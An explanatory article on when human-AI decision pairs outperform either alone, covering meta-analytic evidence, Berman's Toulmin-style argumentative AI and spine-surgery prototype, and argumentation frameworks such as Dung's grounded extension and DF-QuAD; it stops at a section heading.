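# When a human and an AI decide better together, and whether it helps if the AI can argue

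## What it means for a human and an AI to decide better together

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer, and a person makes the final decision after seeing it. Some doctors diagnose prostate cancer and some child welfare agencies screen hotline calls this way. Researchers have long asked when such a pair decides better than the person or the AI would alone. Language models can also give reasons for a recommendation, defend it against objections and revise it, but it is not obvious that any of this improves the decision.

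In a simple case, someone reads a review of a Chicago hotel and decides whether its author really stayed there. The reader also sees an AI's answer, "truthful" or "deceptive", and may accept or overrule it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave this task to paid online workers, who each judged 30 reviews. One group worked unaided, a second saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus, on ten of the reviews, a warning that gave the AI's accuracy on reviews of that type. The researchers told both assisted groups that the AI was 90% accurate, but they had scripted its answers so that only 22 of the 30, or 73%, were right. The unaided workers were right about 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

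### The terms

Researchers judge a human-AI pair by one of two standards. *Augmentation* means that the human is more accurate with the AI's help than alone. *Complementarity*, which some authors call synergy, means that the human and the AI together are more accurate than either one alone. If H, A and P are the accuracy of the human, the AI and the pair, augmentation is P > H and complementarity is P > max(H, A). A worker whose accuracy at labeling reviews rises from 55% to 69% with help from an AI that scores 73% shows augmentation without complementarity. An employer who cared only about accuracy would have the AI label the reviews alone.

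Authors use "synergy" and "augmentation" inconsistently. For example, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that collaboration produces synergy, but it measures the gain over the human alone, which is augmentation.

The *reviewer* is the person who sees the AI's output and makes the final decision. *Reliance* is how often the reviewer follows the AI. *Overreliance* is following it when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. A good deal of overreliance comes from *automation bias*, the tendency to treat a machine's suggestion as a strong guide and stop looking for other information. Cabrera and colleagues saw something similar in another of their tasks, in which workers identified birds in photographs. Unaided workers could tell red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. Workers who saw the AI's answers, which were wrong on four out of five of these pictures,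 did significantly worse.

*Discrimination* is the reviewer's ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A reviewer can have any level of reliance without it. For example, a reviewer who accepts every answer has no discrimination, and neither does one who accepts a random half of them. Reviewers need discrimination to accept fewer wrong answers while also rejecting fewer right ones. Telling them to trust the AI more or less reduces one of these mistakes but increases the other.

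### A hundred cases

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge the same 100 X-rays, deciding whether each one shows a fracture. Working alone, the doctor is right on 70 and the AI on 80. Both are right on 58.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Human wrong | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two agree on 66 X-rays, correctly on 58 and wrongly on 8. They disagree on the other 34, and since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. The AI is right on 22 of these and the doctor on 12. Settling all 34 correctly would bring the pair to 92 correct answers. Tossing a coin would settle 17 correctly on average and bring the total to 75, which is worse than leaving everything to the AI. To beat the AI alone, the doctor has to settle more than 22 of the 34 correctly, or roughly two out of three.

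More reliance cannot get the pair there by itself. Let *a* be the share of the 22 cases on which the doctor follows the AI when it is right, and *b* the share of the 12 on which the doctor follows it when it is wrong. The pair's score is then

58 + 22*a* + 12(1 − *b*) = 70 + 22*a* − 12*b*.

If a doctor can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, *a* and *b* are equal and the score is 70 + 10*a*, which ranges from 70 for a doctor who never follows the AI to 80 for one who always does. A doctor who can partly tell them apart can score above 80, but when the AI is more accurate than the doctor, rejecting too many of its right answers makes this harder. A doctor who accepts 18 of the AI's 22 right answers in these disputes needs to reject only 5 of its 12 wrong ones to reach 81, while a doctor who accepts only 11 of the 22 must reject all 12.

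Except on the 8 shared errors, arguments from the AI can help only in the 34 disagreements. There they must move the doctor towards the AI more often on the 22 cases where the AI is right than on the 12 where the doctor is right. Arguments that are merely persuasive raise *a* and *b* together and bring the pair towards 80 at best. On the shared errors, a weak argument for an answer the doctor would also have given might make the doctor reconsider and correct a few of them, though the same reconsidering could also turn some of the 58 that both had right into errors.

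### What the experiments found up to 2023

The most cited evidence on real pairs is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of many studies. The researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, then followed citations to and from the papers they kept. They included only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met the criteria. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since many experiments had several conditions. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

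The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative number means the pair did worse than what it was compared with.

| Comparisons | Number of effect sizes | Pair against the better party alone | Pair against the human alone |
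|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

On average, the AI helped people a good deal, but the pairs still did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. This shortfall is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It comes from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options or gave a number. In creation tasks, in which people produced something open-ended such as a text, the pairs did better on average than either alone. There were so few effect sizes for creation tasks that the true average could still be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

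Results vary very widely around the averages. In 140 of the 315 comparisons of accuracy in decision tasks, the pair did better than either the human or the AI alone. Some of those results will be due to chance, but complementarity is clearly not a rare accident.

Results differ even more sharply by who was stronger alone, partly because of how complementarity is defined. When the human is stronger, the pair only has to beat the human, so an AI that helps at all produces complementarity. When the AI is stronger, the pair has to beat the AI. People in those experiments gained more from the AI but still performed worse than it did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect another cause: people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. They did not measure this kind of discrimination, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

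They illustrate this with the hotel reviews and the birds. On the reviews, the humans alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On the birds, the humans scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the pair 90%. The arithmetic of the hundred cases fits their explanation. If people can't tell whose answer is better, the pair's accuracy falls between the human's and the AI's. On the reviews, siding with the AI in a random 78% of disagreements would also have given 69%. Choosing at random in this way can't turn 81% and 73% into 90%, so people must have caught some of the AI's mistakes on the birds while accepting its good answers, or else corrected errors that both would have made.

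But the pairs' two scores both seem to come from workers who also saw the accuracy warnings, because only that group did significantly better overall than the unaided workers. Workers who saw only the AI's answer showed no significant overall gain on either task.

On the hotel reviews, workers could have gained much more from the warnings. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary reviews, 2 of the 5 very short ones and 1 of the 5 with many exclamation marks. Each review had two possible answers, so a worker who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the other ten would have been right on 26 of 30, or 87%. But workers with warnings did not do significantly better on those ten than workers without them. Most of their gain came from following the AI on the ordinary reviews.

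In the meta-analysis, explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to how well pairs did. Pairs fell short by 0.25 with an explanation and by 0.21 without one, a difference well within chance. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. These results give little evidence about an AI that can argue, because Vaccaro and colleagues recorded only whether participants got an explanation of some kind, and most of the systems were traditional classifiers or scripted stand-ins. Few people had worked with a conversational model before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the search for studies ended seven months later.

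*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers and found that most experiments lacked features that would help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Without that feedback, people have little chance of learning when to overrule the AI. The studies that did provide it showed higher synergy, but this evidence is tentative.

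In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee commenting on an earlier draft argued that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions because they fear rare, serious errors, which average performance doesn't capture. In the X-ray example, suppose the AI misses one spinal fracture that the doctor would catch, and that this miss is as serious as five ordinary errors. The AI's 20 errors then count as 24. A pair that scores only 78 but catches that fracture makes 22 ordinary errors, so it is the better choice even though it fails the test of complementarity. The published paper accepts the point and recommends measures that weigh errors by their seriousness.

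### Newer evidence, with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, and they rerun the process on a schedule. The run of October 26, 2026 covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of them from the earlier set. Pairs again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

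That repetition is fairly strong evidence that better models have not, by themselves, produced complementarity. Generative AI did not continue the trend in the 2024 data, where the shortfall shrank from −0.56 among papers published in 2020 to a slight gain of 0.11 among those published in 2023.

Still, the second figure rests on much less data than the first, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, supplying 171 effect sizes. Leaving out eight outlying experiments cuts the shortfall to −0.20. The pooled numbers also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they don't measure decision quality alone. Because the agents admit only peer-reviewed papers, much of the evidence must concern models older than those people use now. Errors by the agents seem to be a smaller problem. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions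 it rechecked, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues still want larger, independent audits.

Explanations look better in the new data than in the old. When the AI provided one, people gained more over working alone (p = 0.002). This gain is augmentation, which does not require discrimination. If explanations simply led people to follow a stronger AI more often, the doctor with the X-rays would still improve from 75 towards 80. The feature associated with higher synergy was division of labour, where the human and the AI handle different parts of the task (p = 0.031). The researchers tested each feature separately without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for experiments.

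The evidence in medicine is much thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Two measured the accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation, and their pooled estimate was too imprecise to rule out either severe harm or enormous benefit. In two others, clinicians with a model scored about 5 points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and management. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always outperform it.

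A recent result in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* suggests that the form of the exchange matters. In a second dataset, where people received one-way advice instead of collaborating with the AI, the human-AI teams gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong. In the X-ray example, those are the 20 cases in the "AI wrong" column, where the only possible gain over the doctor alone is in the 8 shared errors. A wrong answer from the AI is unlikely to correct any of them, but a conversation might if it gets the doctor to work through the problem again.

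### Four views

Researchers draw different conclusions from this record, and four views cover most of the ground.

- An AI adds value when it gives reasons for its claims, because the reviewer can then ask whether the reason is sound and whether it fits the case at hand; Berman, in *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration*, proposed this as a hypothesis in 2024 and said that he knew of no data to support it.
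- Hearing reasons is not enough, and people must be able to challenge and change the AI's argument, so that the AI reasons "With Us, Not For Us", as the subtitle of *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) has it.
- Gains come from the human and the AI making different errors, and a pair can collect them with or without arguments as long as it has some way of settling who is right.
- The more accurate party should decide alone, since a weaker partner with the last word mostly subtracts; Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, lend this some support with their finding that people respond too little to an AI's predictions and put in less effort when the AI is confident, though their own policies automate some decisions and leave others to people with AI help.

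## The view that an AI adds value by giving reasons for its claims

When an AI predicts that a person is introverted, a reviewer can treat the prediction as a claim and ask what supports it. People routinely do this with each other, and they accept or reject a colleague's claim partly on the strength of the reasons. Berman hypothesizes that a human-AI pair benefits more from the AI when the reviewer can also ask the AI for its reasons. A reviewer who disagrees with the AI but sees only its answer has little to go on except how often the AI tends to be right.

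The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and two earlier studies that Berman cites provide little evidence for or against this hypothesis because, as far as Berman could tell, no system that researchers had tested could argue. In one of the earlier studies, explanations led people to rely on the AI too much, and in the other they left accuracy unchanged. Berman's case depends on a fairly strict idea of what arguing involves.

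### The parts of an argument

Berman took that idea from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided arguments into parts. Suppose someone makes the *claim* that Sam is introverted. Asked why, the speaker gives a *datum*, the specific fact that Sam doesn't like danceable music. If the listener doesn't see the connection, the speaker supplies a *warrant*, a general rule that links the fact to the claim: people who dislike danceable music are generally introverted. Because the rule has exceptions, a careful speaker adds a *qualifier* and concludes that Sam is "presumably" introverted.

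In conversation, people usually leave out the warrant. Someone who says "It's cold in here, so let's close the window" doesn't need to add that closed windows keep rooms warm. This suggests an objection to Berman, that a reviewer who can supply the missing warrant gains nothing from hearing it. Berman answers that a reviewer can't assume an AI generalises as people do. If it always did, it would have little to add. The warrants that matter most to a reviewer are therefore the ones they would not have guessed.

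### How a warrant could improve a decision

Berman built a browser game, MindTone, to demonstrate his idea. The player guesses from a person's music whether that person is introverted or extraverted. The screen shows some of the person's most-played tracks and bars comparing how energetic, danceable or loud the person's music is with other people's. A chatbot offers its own guess, which comes from a statistical model trained on audio measurements and personality data. When the player asks why, the chatbot gives its strongest datum, for example that the person likes high-energy music. A player who doesn't see the connection can then get the warrant, which is that people who like high-energy music are more likely to be introverted.

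Berman suggests two ways that hearing this warrant could help. First, the player may doubt the generalisation itself. Many people would expect lovers of high-energy music to be outgoing, and a player who thinks so can put less trust in a guess that depends on the opposite. Second, the player may accept the generalisation but doubt that it fits this person. The model works from averages, but the player can see which songs the person listens to, and may know that fans of a band the person likes are not typically withdrawn.

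Both checks could help the reviewer tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Take the 34 disputed X-rays from the earlier example, in which the AI is right on 22 and the doctor on 12. Suppose the doctor overrules the AI whenever its warrant seems unsound or inapplicable to the case, and does so on 8 of the AI's 12 wrong answers but only 4 of its 22 right ones. The pair then gets 58 + 18 + 8 = 84 X-rays right, against 80 for the AI alone. If the warrants seemed doubtful for half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, overruling them would lower the score to 75.

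The first check may not separate right answers from wrong ones this well. A simple statistical model applies the same generalisations to every case, so a bad generalisation will also contribute to some of its right answers. Doubting a generalisation helps mainly when the prediction depends mostly on it. The second check looks more promising, because how well a generalisation fits varies from case to case, and the reviewer may know things about the case that the AI doesn't.

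Some psychological research supports the idea that people are good at this kind of checking. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, whose book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) Berman cites, hold that people are lazy and biased when they produce reasons but much more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. Trouche and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants gave reasons for their answers to logic problems and then judged reasons presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Of those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong.

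Berman's view depends on this pattern, but the pattern comes from an easier situation. Someone judging an argument about a logic problem has the whole problem in front of them. A reviewer needs outside knowledge to judge whether mild back pain really predicts a good result from surgery, and without it may find a false warrant as convincing as a true one.

### Why a list of factors is not an argument

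Some systems in use give reasons that fall well short of Toulmin's scheme. In 2020 the Swedish Public Employment Service introduced a tool that recommends whether a jobseeker should get a place in a support programme called Prepare and Match. A neural network trained on 1.1 million profiles of past jobseekers estimates the person's chance of finding work within six months. The tool combines this estimate with how long the person has been unemployed and gives one of three results: too near the job market to need the programme, suitable for it, or too far from the job market.

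Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, studied the first version of the programme, which the agency replaced in April 2023. Caseworkers saw the recommendation and a ranked list of the ten most important factors, such as age or city of residence. Jobseekers saw the top four. Neither list showed how each factor had affected the recommendation. One caseworker complained in an interview that "one cannot really understand what tilts the scale". The caseworkers formally made the decision, but they had instructions to follow the tool in most cases, and they had to contact a special working group to overrule a negative recommendation.

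Berman (2024), in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, shows how such a list can mislead. The tool might estimate that a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks has a 40% chance of finding work, and classify this person as too near the job market to need the programme. If age lowered that estimate considerably, it appears on the list as an important factor, and a reader will naturally take it as a reason the person is near the job market. In fact, age counted against that conclusion, and the short spell of unemployment outweighed it.

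The agency caused part of this problem. It always put the length of unemployment at the top of the list and ranked the remaining factors with LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of a complicated model. LIME builds a simpler model that roughly imitates the complicated one on similar cases, and uses it to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered the prediction. LIME might show that a jobseeker's age raised the estimated chance by 0.4% and that education lowered it by 0.3%. The agency left out the jobseeker's own details and whether each factor raised or lowered the chance.

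Restoring them would supply a datum but still no warrant. The same goes for SHAP, another popular method, which divides a prediction among the inputs. Berman gives the example of a neural network that classifies Sam as introverted, where LIME identifies danceability as the most important feature. Sam scores 0.34 for liking danceable music, on a scale from 0 to 1. That score is a datum, but it is unclear what rule connects it to the claim. The network may have learned that people below some threshold tend to be introverted, or it may have learned something peculiar to values close to 0.34. It may also treat danceability differently depending on how loud the music is. LIME and SHAP don't show which of these is true, so the reviewer has no general rule to assess.

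Another Swedish authority, the Social Insurance Agency, gave a fuller argument in a letter quoted in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*. The letter explained why the agency was reducing someone's disability compensation. To receive half compensation, a person must have lost at least half their capacity for work. The recipient had worked 24 hours a week for more than three months, so the agency concluded that their capacity had improved and that they now qualified for no more than a quarter. Unlike a jobseeker who learns only that "city of residence" mattered, the recipient can dispute either the datum or the inference. They can show that the record of working hours is wrong, or they can accept the hours and dispute what the agency inferred from them, perhaps with evidence that their health has not improved.

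It is hard to tell whether better reasons would have led to better decisions at the employment service. On past data, the tool was right 68% of the time about whether a jobseeker would need support, compared with 57% for random guessing. Assuming that everyone needed support would have been right 82% of the time, since most registered jobseekers don't find work within six months, but the agency could not have afforded to support everyone. Berman and colleagues found no direct measurement of whether caseworkers made better decisions with the tool than without it.

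Two results bear on whether caseworkers or jobseekers know anything useful that the model doesn't. When the Swedish agency added caseworkers' ratings of jobseekers' motivation and competence to a simpler statistical model, its predictions did not improve. When the Danish employment service trained a model partly on jobseekers' own answers, the most predictive factor was how long they expected to be out of work. In this setting, a warrant might therefore be more useful to the jobseeker than to the caseworker. A jobseeker who has a job offer on the way, for example, is likely to notice that a generalisation about long-term unemployment doesn't fit.

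### Extracting arguments from a linear model

For some kinds of AI, it is possible to produce data and warrants that match what the model actually does. Berman's method works on linear models, which multiply each feature of a case by a fixed number, its coefficient, and add up the results:

ŷ = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₘXₘ

Each X is the value of a feature, and each β is a coefficient the model learned from its training data. The features share a scale on which 0 is average, positive values are above average and negative values are below. The claim is that the person is extraverted if the total ŷ is above zero, and introverted otherwise.

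Suppose a model uses only three features, with invented coefficients and β₀ = 0. Sam listens to music that is much more energetic than average, is less danceable, and has more spoken words.

| Feature | Coefficient | Sam's value | Contribution | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.6 | introverted |
| Danceability | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | introverted |
| Spoken words | 0.2 | 1 | +0.2 | extraverted |
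| Total | | | −0.7 | introverted |

The total is negative, so the claim is that Sam is introverted. Each feature with a negative contribution is a datum for this claim. There are two, since Sam likes high-energy music and music that is hard to dance to. The size of the contribution gives the force of the argument, so high energy is the stronger datum. Its warrant comes from the sign of its coefficient, −0.4. Because the coefficient is negative, more energy always moves the total towards "introverted", so the chatbot can state that the model associates high-energy music with introversion. Spoken words count against the claim, and the chatbot would have to say so to answer a question about them honestly.

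The total also determines the qualifier. In a logistic regression, the type of model MindTone uses, a total of −0.7 corresponds to a 67% probability that Sam is introverted, which justifies "probably" but not "certainly".

With a model this simple, a reviewer can work out what would remain if they rejected one of the reasons. Suppose the player knows that Sam plays high-energy music only because Sam teaches a spinning class. If the player treats Sam's energy score as average, its contribution disappears and the total becomes −0.1. The claim is still more likely than not, but only at 52%, so any other sign that Sam is outgoing should be enough to overturn it. A player who heard only the strongest piece of evidence might wrongly conclude that the claim had no other support, or that it had plenty.

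Berman later extended the method in his doctoral dissertation, *What do you base that conclusion on?* (2026). People tend to give a datum or a warrant but rarely both, so Berman examines whether listeners will fill in the missing part correctly. A patient who hears that surgery will probably go well because they have "relatively mild back pain" will infer that the model associates milder pain with better results. Berman proves that this inference is always right for a linear model.

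The proof compares the patient with a reference case, usually the average patient. If X is the patient's pain, R the average patient's pain and β the coefficient, pain contributes β(X − R) to the difference between the two predictions. The program calls the pain "relatively mild" only if X − R is negative, and offers it as a reason for a good result only if β(X − R) is positive. Both conditions can hold only if β is negative, which means that less pain raises the predicted chance of success for every patient. By the same reasoning, a patient who hears only the warrant can correctly infer that their own pain is milder than average.

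Whether a reason counts for or against a patient can depend on the comparison the program makes. A pain score of 4 out of 10 is mild compared with an average of about 6, which counts in the patient's favour, but severe compared with an ideal surgical candidate's score of 1, which counts against. Both descriptions are accurate, so a reviewer needs to know which comparison the program has made.

The guarantee requires the model to be *additive*, meaning that each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the values of the others. It also requires each feature to have a *monotonic* effect, meaning that increasing the feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction. Neural networks and other opaque models generally have neither property, so the method can't be applied to them directly.

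Suppose the model in the example instead multiplied energy by danceability and then by 0.4. For Sam, this gives 0.4 × 1.5 × (−1) = −0.6, exactly what energy contributed before. For people very similar to Sam, more energy still makes the prediction more introverted, at the same rate as in the linear model. But for someone with a danceability of +1 instead of −1, the same amount of energy contributes +0.6, towards "extraverted". A player who hears that Sam is introverted because of a taste for high-energy music will infer a general rule about energy that the model doesn't contain.

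Berman illustrates the danger with an imaginary bank that adds up the digits of an applicant's annual income and grants the loan if the sum is even. Someone who earns €31,000 gets the loan, because 3 + 1 = 4. The bank then writes that it granted the application on the basis of the applicant's income. This is true, but nearly every applicant will take it to mean that their income was high enough. A reviewer who checks that supposed warrant will find it sensible and approve a decision that was actually based on an arbitrary rule.

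Even for a linear model, the guarantee covers only what a listener infers about the model, not whether the model is right about the world. This can cause trouble for Berman's first mechanism. Suppose patients with severe back pain have usually also had it for a long time, and that both facts are associated with disappointing results from surgery. When two features overlap this much, a linear model can end up with a positive coefficient for the duration of pain. It would then associate long-lasting pain with *better* results, although patients with long-lasting pain do worse. The model's predictions may still be good, because the other coefficient compensates. But a surgeon who heard this warrant would rightly find it absurd, and might reject a sound prediction.

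For this reason, Berman now prefers warrants that begin "The model associates…" to those in his 2024 game, which were worded as statistical facts about people. The new wording is more accurate, but it makes the reviewer's job harder. The reviewer has to judge whether it is reasonable for this model to use a generalisation alongside everything else in the model, rather than whether the generalisation is true.

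Some real relationships rise and then fall, and some features matter only in combination. A model that can't represent these patterns may also predict less accurately than one that can, so an AI that argues faithfully may be defending a less accurate prediction. Berman suggests extending the method to additive models with curved relationships, which would remove part of the restriction. Language models don't have this restriction. They can offer a datum and a warrant for almost any claim, but there is no guarantee that the answer depended on either. MindTone uses GPT-4 only to translate the player's questions into a form the program can process, and it produces replies from fixed templates.

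### What Berman has tested so far

Berman's dissertation contains two studies that involve people and AI predictions, and both are about how people give and understand reasons.

In the larger study, 74 people chatted online in pairs between 2022 and 2024. Each participant first rated ten pieces of music, and an AI estimated their personality from the ratings. One person in each pair, the operator, could see the other's results and a set of charts showing how the AI had reached them, and had to explain the results. The other could see only the chat and had to find out what the results meant. The aim was to learn from these human explanations how a machine might explain naturally.

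This produced 35 dialogues. Only 9 dealt with the basis of the AI's predictions, even though participants had instructions to try to understand what their results were based on. In the rest, people discussed other things, such as what "openness" means or whether they agreed with the result. However, participants had little at stake in the results, and people may ask for reasons more often when they have a real decision to make.

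When operators did explain a prediction, they often argued for it in Toulmin's sense, usually giving a datum but no warrant. The other person often seemed satisfied with that. One participant asked why they had scored low on openness and was told it was because they didn't prefer high-energy, loud music. They objected that none of the music they had heard seemed to fit that description, but then accepted the explanation anyway. In another chat, the operator linked a neuroticism score to the other person's feelings about death metal, which the AI had not used in its prediction. These are anecdotes from a small number of dialogues, but they are not encouraging. Berman's hypothesis depends on reviewers acting on their doubts about a reason, and the first participant voiced a doubt but did not pursue it.

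The second study came closer to a real decision. Swedish spine clinics use a tool that predicts how a patient would fare after surgery, and doctors and patients look at it together in consultations of about 20 minutes. Berman built a version that adds arguments to the predictions. In one example, it shows a 70% chance of a successful outcome, compared with 61% for the average patient. Below this it lists up to three facts in the patient's favour, such as having had leg pain for a relatively short time, and up to three against. Another panel shows the warrants and how much each could affect the prediction. For patients with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, the level of disability can change the predicted chance of success by up to 33 percentage points, and back pain by up to 13.

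In one of these warrants, the model gives patients at university hospitals the lowest chance of success and patients at private clinics the highest, with a difference of up to 7 points. A surgeon who suspects that university hospitals get the more difficult cases could reasonably give this factor less weight for a straightforward patient who happens to live near one. If the model gave only a prediction of 63%, the surgeon would not know that the type of hospital had lowered it from 70%, and so could not make this adjustment.

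Four orthopaedic surgeons tried an early version of the prototype. Three did so in a workshop, and the fourth tried it alone and sent comments by email. One of the four was a collaborator on the research, though not on the prototype. In the workshop, each surgeon received an invented patient profile and imagined the patient asking why the computer gave that chance of success. In one answer that Berman reports, the surgeon explained that the patient's chance of being satisfied was lower than average because of long-lasting back pain, other illnesses and age, which agreed with what the tool showed. Two participants were unsure how to explain that the predictions came from past patients' results. One of them wondered whether to say that the model relied on patients who had given similar answers, when it had learned from everyone with the same diagnosis.

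Another comment is the closest the dissertation comes to showing Berman's first mechanism at work. The tool presented the chance of satisfaction as falling steadily with age, and a participant asked whether the true relationship was a curve. Berman checked the data and confirmed that it was, with satisfaction peaking at around 35 and slightly lower among younger patients. The warrant had let an expert find a real flaw in the model that a list of important factors would have hidden. But the flaw was too small to matter for most patients, and nobody examined whether noticing it would have improved a decision.

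Neither study measured accuracy. The chats involved no decision to get right, and the surgeons explained predictions for invented patients without choosing a treatment. Berman writes that the effect of his dialogue system on people's decisions "has not been studied" and lists it as a subject for future research. The hypothesis therefore had no more direct support in 2026 than in 2024, when he knew of none. Berman has shown that a machine can give arguments that accurately reflect how it works, at least if it is simple enough, and that a few surgeons found them informative.

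Measuring the quality of decisions would also require more than checking whether the predictions came true. The spine tool predicts how patients will do after surgery, but a doctor and patient choosing a treatment need to know how much better the patient would do with surgery than without it. Someone with mild pain may be likely to end up satisfied either way, so "The patient has relatively mild back pain" can be a good reason to believe the prediction without being a good reason to operate. Berman proposes applying the same method to models that estimate this difference, so that the tool could give reasons for the choice of treatment itself. He also mentions an ongoing follow-up study of how people talk through joint decisions when they have an AI that gives arguments, an AI that doesn't, or no AI.

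## The view that people must be able to change the AI's argument

Berman's spine tool can't take a surgeon's objections into account, so a surgeon who thinks the type of hospital shouldn't count against a particular patient has to make the adjustment mentally. This is manageable for a single factor in a linear model, but harder when other steps in a longer argument depend on the doubtful one.

In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago, Toni and Yeoh propose that people should be able to correct the AI's reasoning directly. The AI would set out its reasoning as a network of arguments. A person could add an argument, remove one or change how much it counts, and the system would then recompute its conclusion. Most explainable AI instead explains a decision that an opaque model has already made. Some tools let the user ask what the model would have predicted from different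 facts, but they don't change how the model reasons. The proposal is closer to *evaluative AI*, which offers evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation.

### Three components

A language model generates the arguments and labels which ones support or attack others. A separate program, the *solver*, then applies a fixed rule to determine which conclusions to accept. The language model may generate different arguments each time, but the solver always gives the same result for the same arguments.

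Each argument also comes with a reference to the passage it came from, such as a line in the patient's notes or a clinical guideline. A user who doubts the argument can look up the passage. If the passage doesn't exist, the model may have made up the argument.

Finally, when the user edits an argument, the solver recalculates everything that depends on it. In the paper's example, a system recommends medication X because the patient's symptoms match condition Y and X treats Y effectively. The physician knows of a contraindication, a reason why this patient should not take X, and adds it as an attack on the argument that X is effective. After recalculating, the solver may recommend avoiding X.

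This could help most when the person has information that the AI lacks. The physician supplies the missing fact, and the solver traces its effects through the rest of the argument, including any that the physician would have overlooked. However, the paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

### Argumentation frameworks

Many of the rules that solvers use go back to a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. An *argumentation framework* in Dung's sense is a set of arguments together with a list of which ones attack which. The content of the arguments plays no part in the calculation. Suppose there are three:

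- A: The patient should take X.
- B: The patient's notes record an allergy to X.
- C: A later test ruled the allergy out.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The solver first accepts every argument that has no attackers, which here is only C. It then adds any argument that the accepted ones *defend* by attacking all of its attackers. C defends A, so the solver accepts A too. It repeats this step until it can add nothing more. The result, {A, C}, is the *grounded extension*, the most cautious of several sets that Dung defined. If B and C attacked each other, perhaps because two laboratories disagreed about the allergy, every argument would have an attacker. The grounded extension would then be empty, and the solver would recommend nothing.

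This simple scheme fits many situations. In *Abstract Argumentation for Hybrid Intelligence Scenarios*, Ho, de Boer and colleagues surveyed 21 research projects on combining human and machine intelligence. Fourteen had to deal with conflicting information, and the researchers judged argumentation suitable for ten of those. They were judging whether the scheme can represent the conflicts, not whether it leads to better decisions.

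Reasons in medicine are rarely all or nothing, so most recent systems use a *quantitative bipolar* framework. "Bipolar" means that arguments can support as well as attack each other. Each argument has a *base score* from 0 to 1, which is its credibility before the solver factors in any others. A scoring rule then turns the base scores into final strengths.

One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, introduced. It works from the outermost arguments towards the claim. For each argument, it first combines the strengths v₁, v₂, …, vₙ of the supporters into one number:

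vₛ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

It combines the attackers into vₐ in the same way. An argument with no supporters has vₛ = 0, and one with no attackers has vₐ = 0. If v₀ is the argument's base score, its strength is then

v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if support is at least as strong as attack,

v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if attack is stronger.

Support therefore moves an argument part of the way from its base score towards 1, and attack moves it part of the way towards 0. Rago, Čyras and Toni show in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that when the base score is 0.5, both lines reduce to 0.5 + 0.5(vₛ − vₐ).

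"DF" stands for "discontinuity-free", because DF-QuAD removes a fault in an earlier rule that made scores jump. Rago and colleagues illustrate the fault with a choice about who should control the ventilation in a dining room. Leaving it to the users scored 0.95 with one argument in its favour. Adding a weak objection, that careless users might waste energy, cut the score to 0.675 under the earlier rule but only to 0.85 under DF-QuAD. If every base score is 1 and there are no supports, DF-QuAD agrees with Dung's method, giving arguments in the grounded extension a strength of 1 and the rest 0.

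### How the shape of the graph can decide the outcome

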